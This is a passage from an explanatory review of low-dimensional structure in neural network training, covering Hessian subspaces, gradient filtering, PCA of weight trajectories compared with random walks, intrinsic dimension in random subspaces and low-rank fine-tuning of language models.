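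Part of the gain may come from tuning, because BSFA has two more settings than the baseline. It is also unclear whether the directions BSFA separates in the language models are the Hessian's steepest ones. Zhou and colleagues left the embedding and output layers to the ordinary optimiser, but in the language model Meterez and colleagues studied, the steepest directions lay mostly in the output layer when batches were small. Treating each block separately also ignores the connections between blocks, which Granziol and Juarev found to be large. The speed-up shows that separating strongly oscillating directions from the rest is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the dominant subspace.

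### Filtering without the Hessian

In *DOME*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2026) removed the noisy directions from the gradient altogether. At each step, they compare each example's gradient with the mini-batch average and use the differences to update a running estimate of the top directions of the gradient covariance. They then subtract from the gradient its projection onto those directions.

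For ten-class problems, the researchers removed 100 directions, matching the ten large and ninety smaller outliers that Papyan attributed to pairs of classes and labels. They trained a ResNet-8 with 78,000 weights on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they trained a ResNet-18 with 11.3 million weights and removed 200 directions. Averaged over five runs, filtering gave both networks a slightly lower training loss and a higher accuracy than unfiltered training at the same step. In a small transformer that sorted texts into 70 classes, filtering helped a little at first but made no difference by the end.

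These runs filtered the gradient from the first step, whereas Song and colleagues waited for it to align. The results suggest that early training can also work without the noisiest directions, although the estimate of those directions is crude at first.

The filtered directions stand in for the Hessian's steep ones. Nicolas and colleagues justify the substitution by equating the gradient covariance with the Gauss–Newton matrix, but the two are exactly equal only if labels occur with the probabilities that the network predicts. Liao and Kyrillidis found that the top directions of the two matrices nearly coincide in small classifiers, but only for about nine directions, not a hundred.

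Filtering helped much more when the gradient had to be compressed, as it might be when several computers train a network together. Nicolas and colleagues compressed a gradient of d numbers to m numbers by multiplying it by a random m × d matrix R, and recovered an estimate by multiplying by Rᵀ. The estimate is right on average, but its error spreads over all directions and is typically √(d/m) times as long as the gradient, or about 32 times as long at a compression rate d/m of 1,000. If the filter first removes a part with a dominant fraction of 0.95, the remaining gradient is 31% as long as the original, so the error also shrinks to 31% of its previous length.

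The experiments support this reasoning. Adam performed similarly with and without filtering under light compression, but under heavy compression the filtered version had much higher test accuracy. On MNIST at a compression rate of 1,000, removing even ten or fewer directions helped. The benefit increased until about 100 directions were removed. Removing many more reduced accuracy, presumably because the filter had begun to remove useful parts of the bulk.

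### The same split in distributed training

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) repeated the projection experiment with several copies of a network. In Local SGD, each copy, or worker, takes a few SGD steps on its own data, and then all the workers replace their weights with the average. This requires less communication than sharing every gradient.

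The experiments used four workers, averaged every five steps, on networks and tasks close to those of Song and colleagues, with 5,000 training examples each. At each averaging, the workers' combined movement was projected onto either the dominant subspace or the bulk. Runs restricted to the dominant subspace stalled or diverged, while runs restricted to the bulk matched ordinary Local SGD or were slightly faster. The result therefore holds for the sum of several steps as well as for single steps.

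The workers' disagreements also provide a cheap estimate of the steep directions. All the workers start each round from the same weights, so they drift apart only because of their different mini-batches. After τ steps, the variance of a worker's distance from the average along a direction with curvature λ is approximately proportional to

σ²[1 + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)^(2(τ−1))]

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. High curvature makes the bracket smaller, because it pulls the workers back together, unless ηλ is so large that the steps overshoot. The workers still disagree most in steep directions because the noise there is much larger. Suppose σ² is proportional to λ, with η = 0.05 and τ = 5. For a curvature of 20 the bracket is 1, and for a curvature of 0.1 it is 4.9. The variance is still about 40 times as large in the steep direction.

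Storing recent disagreements and projecting onto their span removed a substantial part of the gradient's dominant component in all three networks. Storing more disagreements and averaging more often both improved the estimate. Storing 24 disagreements and averaging every two steps worked about as well as storing 48 and averaging every five steps.

Dimlioglu and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the ordinary method, then used these estimated directions to scale the dominant and bulk parts separately. Enlarging the bulk part made the training loss fall faster, and shrinking it slowed training severely, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. Shrinking the dominant part also tended to speed up training, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found little effect. The difference may arise because a learning rate chosen for the lowest final loss already puts the steep directions close to instability.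 These tests used small networks and measured only training loss.

### Few directions may still be enough

Together, these experiments refute the claim that, once the gradient has aligned with the dominant subspace, the loss keeps falling mainly because of movement within that subspace. The direct evidence comes from small classifiers, but it covers several architectures, optimisers and causes of alignment. The evidence for language models depends on approximate subspaces and on the valley picture of the loss landscape.

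The success of bulk-only training does not show that learning needs many directions. The fully connected network of Dimlioglu and colleagues has 199,210 weights, so bulk-only training removes ten directions and leaves 199,200. The network could have learned along 15 of those or along 15,000.

These results do not conflict with GaLore's success, because its subspaces are large enough to include much of the bulk.

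Li, Tan and colleagues trained an image classifier in a 15-dimensional trajectory subspace. Song and colleagues similarly point out that this subspace is not the dominant one. In the two-weight example, principal component analysis of the path would pick out a line close to the y axis, almost perpendicular to the dominant subspace.

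## The path of the weights through training

The trajectory subspace describes a whole training run, whereas the dominant subspace describes the loss around a single point. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the trajectory subspace from checkpoints, which are the weights saved during the run. It treats the checkpoints as vectors w₁, …, w_t, with one entry per weight, and subtracts their average from each. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred checkpoints vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. The variances along all the components add up to the total variance, so each component explains a definite share of it. The first d components span the d-dimensional trajectory subspace.

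Suppose we save the first 1,000 positions of full-batch descent in the three-weight example. The path lies in a plane, so two principal components explain all the variance. The first explains 99.5% and lies within one degree of b rather than near the steepest direction, a, because p vanishes within a few steps while q takes hundreds.

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) used PCA to plot the paths that image classifiers' weights took during training, and found that two dimensions captured 40% to 90% of the paths' variation.

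### Training again inside the plane

Li, Tan and colleagues went further and trained networks inside such a plane. Their method, dynamic linear dimensionality reduction (DLDR), has five steps:

1. Train the network normally with SGD and save the weights after every epoch.
2. Subtract the average from each checkpoint and put the results in the columns of an n × t matrix W, where n is the number of weights.
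3. Find the d largest eigenvalues σᵢ² of the t × t matrix WᵀW, and their eigenvectors vᵢ.
4. Compute uᵢ = Wvᵢ/σᵢ. These are the first d principal components in weight space.
5. Return to the original starting weights and train again, projecting every gradient onto the span of u₁, …, u_d.

The small matrix in step 3, WᵀW, makes the method practical. PCA requires the eigenvectors of WWᵀ, which has about 6 billion entries for a network with 78,330 weights. With 30 checkpoints, WᵀW has only 900 entries. If WᵀWv = σ²v, then multiplying both sides by W gives WWᵀ(Wv) = σ²(Wv), so Wv is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue.

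Li, Tan and colleagues first tried this on a ResNet-8 with 78,330 weights, trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. The first five components explained over 90% of the variance. Retraining in 15 dimensions gave a test accuracy of 85.18%, compared with 83.84% for SGD on all the weights. In earlier work, training in a random 7,982-dimensional subspace had given only 58.35%.

They then trained eleven architectures, with 0.78 to 28.5 million weights, on CIFAR-100, always in 40 dimensions. With planes from the first 100 epochs, eight of the eleven had higher test accuracy than after 200 epochs of SGD, and the other three fell short by at most 0.42 percentage points. With planes from the first 50 epochs, ten fell short, by up to 2.51 points. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of four of the architectures.

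| Network | SGD, 50 epochs | SGD, 100 epochs | SGD, 200 epochs | 40 dimensions, from 50 epochs | 40 dimensions, from 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 58.38 | 59.90 | 68.87 | 68.72 | 70.18 |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.39 | 64.57 | 76.76 | 74.25 | 76.34 |
| GoogLeNet | 62.32 | 66.32 | 76.88 | 75.66 | 77.27 |
| SqueezeNet | 59.52 | 58.56 | 70.29 | 69.89 | 70.60 |

With so few numbers to adjust, they could also use BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from successive gradients and takes steps like those of Newton's method. They trained a ResNet-18 in 120 dimensions on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Finding the plane took 60 epochs, and reaching an accuracy of 69.72% took 4 more, compared with 69.79% for 90 epochs of SGD. The method saved about 30% of the total training time. A trajectory plane suits such methods better than the dominant subspace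 because the plane contains directions in which the loss keeps falling.

Li, Tan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such planes in extremely wide networks, whose scores are nearly linear functions of the weights during training. Every gradient is then a combination of the rows of one fixed matrix, which holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights at the start of training. If a few singular values of this matrix are much larger than the rest, the path stays close to a low-dimensional plane. They accept that these conditions are too ideal for real networks, so they rely on experiments to support their claim.

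### How low-dimensional a random walk looks

A path can have a high explained variance without preferring any direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied walks in which every step is random, independent of the others and zero on average. They proved that for a long walk in far more dimensions than it has steps, the k-th principal component explains a share of

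6/(π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 76% for the first two together, which they round to 60% and 80%. The first five explain 89%, and the first fifteen explain 96%.

The proof uses the fact that random vectors in very many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If each step is scaled to length one, the dot product of the positions after i and j steps is close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of i and j. The matrix of these dot products is therefore nearly the same for every walk of t random steps. After centring, the kth eigenvector of this matrix is a wave whose ith entry is close to cos(πki/t), and the largest eigenvalues are close to t²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the eigenvalues add up to about t²/6, and dividing each eigenvalue by this total gives the formula.

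A walk of 1,000 steps can thus look low-dimensional even though every step goes in a new direction. Its first two components also trace a smooth parabola when plotted against each other, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, so a smooth curve in a plot of a training run is not evidence of structure either.

Li, Tan and colleagues found 90% of the variance in five components, which is almost exactly what a random walk would give. Two components of a random walk explain 76%, which is within the 40% to 90% range in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that training uses few directions.

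Training is not purely a random walk. If a random walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found roughly this pattern in a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet. They recorded 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. The first component explained a larger share of the variance than it would in a random walk, especially at the end, while the shares of the others generally matched the formula.

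Some later studies use a random walk as a control. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the first component explained 68–83% of the movement of attention weights in runs with grokking. These values were 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline, although 68% is not much more than 61%. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies the paths of trained token embeddings instead of network weights, makes its control by keeping the lengths of the steps, shuffling their order and randomising their directions. Such a walk could account for much of the low dimension of the paths in its smaller models.

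### What retraining adds

Successful retraining is better evidence than explained variance, because a plane fitted to a random walk would be unlikely to contain a good classifier. But the number of dimensions means little by itself. If we can choose the subspace after training, one dimension is enough, because a straight line joins the starting weights to the trained ones. For the largest of the eleven CIFAR-100 networks, describing the directions of a 40-dimensional plane takes about 1.1 billion numbers, all computed from a training run that used the labels.

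Li, Tan and colleagues point out that retraining does better than the checkpoints that defined the plane, so it cannot simply be recovering them. In DenseNet-121, SGD had an accuracy of 64.57% after 100 epochs, and retraining in the plane defined by checkpoints from those epochs reached 76.34%. But SGD was still using its initial learning rate. The rate fell tenfold at epoch 150, and by epoch 200 SGD's accuracy had risen to 76.76%. In the valley picture, the early checkpoints lie high on the walls, and a lower learning rate lets the weights settle. Retraining also ended with ten epochs at a tenth of its initial learning rate, so it could have gained accuracy in the same way.

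Averaging the checkpoints might do this without retraining. Suppose each checkpoint is a point on the valley floor plus independent noise. Averaging 20 checkpoints cuts the squared length of the noise to a twentieth, and on a quadratic loss it cuts the extra loss from the noise by the same factor. The average lags behind the latest point on the floor, but giving later checkpoints more weight reduces the lag. All such averages lie in the plane through the checkpoints, so they are close to the fitted plane. Li, Tan and colleagues suggest that noise reduction may explain why retraining in 15 dimensions beat SGD. They do not report the accuracy of averaged checkpoints, so the gain from retraining itself is unknown.

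Even if averaging explained the whole gain, the experiment would show that the directions used in the first 100 epochs are enough to reach about the accuracy SGD has after 200. It does not show that SGD stays in the plane after epoch 100, or that a network confined to the plane would resist wrong labels. The section *Whether the small subspace accounts for generalisation in practice* discusses resistance to wrong labels.

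### Looking for structure beyond a random walk

PCA finds flat subspaces, but a path could also follow a curved surface with few dimensions. Fjellström and Nyström (2022) looked for such surfaces in *Deep Learning, Stochastic Gradient Descent and Diffusion Maps*. A diffusion map uses a random walk between saved weight vectors, in which jumps to nearby vectors are more likely. They took the number of large eigenvalues in the matrix of jump probabilities as the dimension. Their measure of distance counts differences less in directions with strong gradient noise.

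Fjellström and Nyström studied two networks with 515 weights each, one that classified iris flowers and one that predicted the fuel consumption of cars. They estimated the dimension of the weights' path as 17 for the iris network and 18 for the car network. The iris estimate was the same at every batch size, including the full batch. But the estimate depends heavily on the scale that determines which points count as near, which they chose by hand. One published rule for setting the scale gave a dimension of 2, while counting eigenvalues at the same scale gave 868, more than the number of weights. Among iris networks of different depths, the dimension varied between 12 and 23 with no clear trend, and it was 21 for a network that had trained badly.

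Another option is to analyse the movements between checkpoints instead of the positions. Later positions in a random walk include all the earlier steps, which makes them similar to one another, but the steps themselves are nearly perpendicular. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, applied this idea to language models:

1. Save the weights every 200 steps and take the differences between neighbouring checkpoints.
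2. For ten consecutive differences, form the 10 × 10 matrix of their dot products. The square roots of its eigenvalues are the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ₁₀.
3. Find the k for which the ratio σ_k/σ_{k+1} is largest. Count the first k directions as signal and the rest as noise.

For a random walk with equal steps in very many dimensions, all these ratios are close to 1. In a model with 51 million weights trained on simple stories, the largest ratio was σ₂/σ₃, peaking at about 1.75, so Xu counted two signal directions. The ratio rose while the loss fell fastest, then levelled off. It collapsed after about 7,500 of the 10,000 steps, around the time the validation loss stabilised. All four runs followed this pattern.

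Xu reports three signal directions for GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights. Xu got that number by choosing the ratio that best tracked the validation loss, whereas the largest-ratio rule gives one or two directions, depending on the stage of training.

The boundary may not separate signal from noise. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), Xu analysed a similar 51-million-weight model and found that the largest ratio usually came after the first direction rather than the second. All ten singular values were at least eight times the threshold for detecting structure in random noise, so Xu concluded that there was no group of pure noise directions. The evidence therefore supports one or two directions of unusually strong movement within each window of 2,000 steps, but it does not show that the others are noise.

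In the same paper, Xu also applied PCA to the total movement from the starting weights, without subtracting the average. One direction, the "backbone", explained 78–81% of this movement in every block of the model. This again matches a random walk, for which the first component of uncentred PCA explains 8/π², or about 81%.

Comparing separate parts of the run gives better evidence of structure. The cosine between the main direction of the first 4,000 steps and that of the last 6,000 was 0.32. In a random walk through 25 million dimensions it would be almost zero, so part of the direction persisted. But a cosine of 0.32 corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees, so most of the main direction had changed. Xu changed the training objective at step 4,000, which may account for some of the change in direction.

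### AdamW and SGD

Xu compared AdamW with SGD on the same model, using the checkpoints between steps 600 and 2,000. With AdamW, the first component explained 62% of the movement, and it took nine to explain 95%. With SGD, the first component explained practically 100%, both with and without momentum. The SGD paths were closer to a single line than the AdamW paths, although *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* describes the backbone as absent under SGD.

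These SGD runs had learned little. After 4,000 steps, their validation loss was 5.10 with momentum and 8.12 without, compared with 1.59 for AdamW. The straight paths probably come from weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same small proportion at each step and, on its own, would move the weights straight towards zero. With Xu's settings, weight decay alone would move the weight vector by about 55% of its initial length in the run with momentum and 40% in the run without, a ratio of 1.36. Xu measured distances of 54.2 and 40.2, a ratio of 1.35.

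Xu also compared the optimisers at similar losses, but the run using SGD with momentum was on a plateau at that point, and its weights hardly moved. So the experiment gives little information about the paths SGD takes when it trains a network well. Li, Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-8 well with SGD, and the path of its weights was not a straight line.

### Paths through the space of predictions

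Two networks can have very different weights and still make the same predictions. For example, reordering a network's hidden neurons moves it to another point in weight space without changing its outputs. Networks of different sizes do not share a weight space. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) avoids these problems by representing each network by the probabilities it assigns to each class for each image. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, these probabilities form a space with 450,000 dimensions.

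They measured the distance between two networks as the average over the images of

−log Σ_c √(p_c q_c)

where p_c and q_c are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c. If one gives two classes 90% and 10% and the other gives both 50%, the distance for that image is 0.11. A relative of PCA then places all the networks in a few dimensions so as to reproduce the distances. The quality of the result, called explained stress, is one minus the relative error in the centred table of distances.

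Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 combinations of architecture, optimiser, settings and starting weights on CIFAR-10, and saved 151,407 checkpoints. Three dimensions gave an explained stress of 76%, and fifty gave 98%. For predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images, three dimensions gave 63%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions gave 84%.

Each path looks low-dimensional, but so would a single random walk, which would score about 92% on this scale with three dimensions. The overlap between the paths is more interesting, because thousands of independent walks would have almost no directions in common. Some overlap is inevitable, because the networks start with nearly equal probabilities for all classes and the successful ones end close to the correct training labels. But they also took a similar route in between, and it was not the shortest one. Even networks that had first learned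 random labels soon joined this route when training switched to the correct labels.

Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Larger networks took much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but made more progress per step. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) similarly found that the paths of Pythia language models of different sizes overlapped in the leading principal components and looked more like noise in the later ones.

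The data may explain much of this. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, found that linear classifiers trained on the same images trace out a similar low-dimensional surface. They analysed linear regression, where the vector r of errors on n training examples changes at each step as

r ← (I − ηK)r

The entries of K are the dot products between pairs of inputs, divided by n. Training takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to substantially reduce the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ. For typical images, text and sounds, the eigenvalues fall very quickly. If the first is 1 and each later one is 1/e of the one before, then 1,000 steps with η = 0.5 substantially reduce the error in only about seven directions. The path also has fewer dimensions when the initial weights are small compared with those needed to fit the targets.

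The low-dimensional paths of these linear models come from the structure of the inputs and the limited length of training. A lack of flexibility can't explain them, because the models have more weights than examples and could fit any labels. The similarity with real networks suggests the same explanation for those networks, but the proofs cover only linear models and closely related methods.

### Whether the path follows the steep directions

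While a network is still learning, its weights generally do not move along the Hessian's steepest directions. Experiments by Song and colleagues show that the gradient can point almost entirely into the dominant subspace while the weights travel through the bulk. In Xu's 51-million-weight model, the backbone was nearly perpendicular to the leading directions of the Fisher matrix. The curvature along it was between 1.35 and 12.4 times that along a random direction at the four checkpoints Xu examined. For comparison, a Hessian with ten eigenvalues of 50 and 90,000 of 0.01 would have about 3,200 times as much curvature along its steepest directions as along a random one.

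Noise alone also spreads the weights most along flat directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed this for a random walk in a quadratic bowl with equally strong noise in every direction. The pull towards the minimum soon stops the walk from spreading further in directions of high curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about one step at curvature 100, but about 5,000 steps at curvature 0.01. The flattest directions therefore dominate the principal components of a long walk.

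PCA can still find the steep directions if we apply it to individual steps, as Zhou and colleagues did. Suppose the weights jump between 0.1 and −0.1 in a steep direction while drifting by 0.001 per step in a flat one. Over 1,000 steps, the variance of the positions is 0.01 in the steep direction and 0.083 in the flat one, so PCA of the positions ranks the flat direction first. But each step covers 0.2 in the steep direction and 0.001 in the flat one, so PCA of the steps ranks the steep direction first.

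The two sets of directions may come closer together late in training, when the weights mostly fluctuate around one place. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) assumes that they are close at this stage, though perhaps not exactly aligned. Even then, the weights can drift, and *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) found those of a small convolutional network still moving in one direction at a nearly constant speed. Subtracting this movement can distort the principal components, so the study used the Hessian's eigenvectors instead.

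## Training in randomly chosen subspaces

Unlike a trajectory subspace, the random plane that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues used to measure intrinsic dimension owes nothing to the labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw the starting weights θ₀ in the usual way. Then draw a random N × d matrix P whose columns have length one, where N is the number of weights. Keep both fixed.
2. Set θ = θ₀ + Pz. The d numbers in z start at zero, so training begins at the usual starting weights.
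3. Train only z. By the chain rule its gradient is Pᵀg, so each step changes the weights by −ηPPᵀg.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the accuracy that ordinary training gives.

The smallest d that succeeds is the intrinsic dimension. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, so PPᵀ is close to a projection onto the subspace. Each step is therefore close to an ordinary gradient step without its component outside the subspace.

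Li, Farkhoor and colleagues chose 90% because the dimension needed to match ordinary training exactly varied widely. It could be almost as large as N when the baseline was well tuned, and much smaller when restricting training to a subspace happened to raise accuracy slightly.

The trained network takes little space to store, since two random seeds and the d numbers in z are enough to rebuild it, but it still has N weights when it runs. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) points out that the method does not find a small set of weights that matter.

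### Ten constraints on a thousand weights

In the 1,000-weight example from the opening section, ten groups of 100 weights must sum to 1, 2, …, 10. Let A be the 10 × 1,000 matrix that adds up each group, and let b = (1, 2, …, 10). Training in the plane succeeds if some z satisfies

APz = b − Aθ₀

This is a set of ten linear equations in d unknowns, with random coefficients. It almost certainly has exactly one solution when d = 10 and none when d = 9. In general, if the solutions form a flat set with s dimensions in an N-dimensional weight space, a random plane must have at least N − s dimensions to meet it. Here that is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

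Ordinary gradient descent moves in ten other directions, because it changes every weight in a group by the same amount, which is the shortest way to correct the sums. The subspace overlap between these ten directions and ten random ones is only about 0.01, so training in the random subspace typically has to move the weights about 47 times as far as ordinary gradient descent does to find a solution. With 20 random dimensions, it moves them about ten times as far.

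A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that there are many solutions, but ordinary training can still move outside a small subspace. For example, if we add a small random movement along the 990 free directions to every step of ordinary training, the loss and the intrinsic dimension stay the same, but the path spreads over all 1,000 dimensions.

The same reasoning applies to the digit classifier with 199,210 weights and an intrinsic dimension of about 750. A random 750-dimensional plane contains on average 0.4% of the squared length of any vector chosen independently of it, including the total movement SGD makes in the full weight space from the same starting weights. So the good network in the plane is far from the one SGD finds in the full space.

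### How many dimensions small networks need

The table gives some of the measurements. The target was 50% accuracy for CIFAR-10 and 90% of the best reward for the three control tasks.

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
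| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated figure walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The shuffled-pixel runs applied the same random rearrangement to every image. This makes no difference to a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, but it destroys the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on. The convolutional network's intrinsic dimension rose nearly fivefold, to well above that of the fully connected network. The intrinsic dimension therefore depends on both the task and how well the network suits it. It also depends on the labels, as *Whether the small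 subspace accounts for generalisation in practice* describes.

The intrinsic dimension depends much less on the number of weights. Across 20 fully connected MNIST networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every added weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues warn that no conclusion about the set's volume follows, because volumes in spaces of different dimension are not comparable.

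An accuracy of about 90% is low for MNIST, so a very small network might reach it too. One test of this was to train 1,000 small networks in the ordinary way. To match the accuracy reached in the random plane, fully connected networks still needed more weights than the plane had dimensions. The gap was smaller for convolutional networks.

Some tasks need far fewer dimensions. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), small networks trained on a physical equation reached the usual loss in ten random dimensions, though they took longer. The ImageNet network, by contrast, could not reach its target even with 40% as many dimensions as weights.

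### Redrawing the plane at every step

Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, drew a new random subspace at every step. They trained the same 78,330-weight ResNet-8 that Li, Tan and colleagues later used for their trajectory subspace, and divided the random directions among its layers. The table gives the network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

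| Training | Dimensions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random plane | 7,982 | 58.35% |
| New random plane at each step | 7,982 | 70.26% |
| New random plane at each step | 3,328 | 70.37% |
| SGD on all the weights | 78,330 | 83.84% |

Redrawing the plane lets training reach any point in weight space. Ten random planes of 7,982 dimensions are enough to span that space, and training uses thousands of them. On average, the projected gradient points the same way as the full gradient but is shorter, so the method resembles SGD with a smaller learning rate and extra noise. The improvement of 12 percentage points therefore shows how much staying in one plane hurts training, but it is not evidence that training needs few directions.

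The method works to a degree even in very small subspaces. A convolutional network with about 122,000 weights, trained using two random directions per step, reached 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million steps, compared with 68% for SGD.

Gressmann and colleagues suggest that the number of directions per step limits the final accuracy. The switching experiments suggest that noise causes this limit. A lack of reachable solutions does not explain it, because the steps can eventually reach any point.

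When training began with SGD and then switched to redrawn random subspaces, accuracy fell to the level that redrawn subspaces reach alone. Slow progress cannot explain the drop, because the weights had already reached a better network. With 7,982 dimensions out of 78,330, the noise from the projection is about three times as long as the useful part of the step. The learning rate was not retuned at the switch, so a smaller one might have kept more of the accuracy.

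### When a random plane meets a low-loss region

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, explain when training in a fixed random subspace succeeds. They trained small image classifiers several times in subspaces of each dimension and recorded how often the loss reached a target. The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of dimensions. This threshold dimension rose as the target loss was lowered, and fell when they first trained all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps and drew the subspace through the resulting weights.

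They explain this by comparing the low-loss region to the moon in the night sky. The closer the moon is, the more of the sky it covers, and the more likely someone looking in a random direction is to see it. For a network, the sky is a sphere of radius one around the starting weights, and the low-loss region covers a patch of it. A random plane through the starting weights reaches the region only if one of the plane's directions hits the patch.

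The size that matters is the patch's Gaussian width w. To calculate it, draw a vector with independent standard normal entries, measure how far the patch extends along it, halve the result and average over many draws. A theorem by Gordon then puts the threshold near

d = N − w²

so w² acts like the dimension of the low-loss region as seen from the start. In the 1,000-weight example w² is about 990, which again gives a threshold of about ten. Below the threshold, a random plane almost certainly misses the region. Above it, the theory guarantees a hit only if the patch is convex, and the low-loss region of a real network need not produce a convex patch.

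For a quadratic loss, Larsen and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit on the threshold. If the minimum is a distance R from the start and the loss must come within ε of its lowest value, the limit is

Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + 2ε/R²)

This is the effective dimensionality of Maddox and colleagues, with their constant set to 2ε/R². If a Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 50 and 10,000 of 0.0001, and ε is 0.1, the limit is about 105 dimensions when R is 1. It rises to about 576 when R is 10, because the very flat directions contribute more at a greater distance.

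The limit allows for the worst possible direction from the start to the minimum. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, take the actual direction into account. Let Δᵢ be the distance to the minimum along eigenvector i, and choose κ so that the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) equals d. The lowest excess loss in a random d-dimensional plane is then, on average, about

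½ Σᵢ κλᵢΔᵢ² / (λᵢ + κ)

Spreading the distance in the example equally over all the eigenvectors lowers the two estimates to about 105 and 60. On synthetic quadratics, changing only the direction to the minimum changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37.

For six quadratic losses that Cheng and colleagues built from the curvature of small trained networks, the formula's predictions were within 1% of the measured thresholds. The geometry helps explain why a threshold exists, but it predicted the threshold less accurately for real training. For a convolutional network with 19,466 weights, the quadratic threshold from the usual starting weights was 431 dimensions, but real training needed 3,072 or 6,144 for half the runs to reach their target loss, depending on how the random directions were built. For a fully connected network with 6,634 weights, the quadratic threshold was too high, at 1,478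 dimensions compared with 939 for real training in a fully random plane.

Larsen and colleagues also trained in subspaces fitted to the path of an earlier training run, much as Li, Tan and colleagues did. Between 20 and 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy, far fewer than were needed in a random subspace.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a new task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the random-plane method to fine-tuning, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, a plain matrix P with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. They replaced it with a product of simple random matrices that can be applied without storing P. They also used some of the d numbers to scale the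 changes in each layer.

The table gives the intrinsic dimension for two tasks in which the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 sentence pairs for training, and QQP has about 363,000 question pairs.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The target is easier to reach than it sounds. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, training in the random subspace has to reach only 76.5%, and guessing between two equally common answers already gives about 50%. Still, a few hundred dimensions are very few for such a large model.

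Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining never used those tasks. Among existing models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Checkpoints with lower intrinsic dimensions also did better on new data, but longer pretraining could cause both, so the correlation does not show that a low dimension improves generalisation. The section *What a low dimension can prove about error on new data* covers the error bounds that they and others derive from such planes.

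### From low-rank adapters to thirteen numbers

These results helped to motivate LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes each m × n weight matrix W and trains a low-rank change to it:

W′ = W + BA

where B is m × r and A is r × n. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and r = 1, this means training 8,192 numbers where full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million. Unlike a random plane, LoRA can choose its directions during training, because it adjusts both B and A. Its possible changes do not form a flat plane either, since the sum of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two.

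Even with r = 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to as few as one with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

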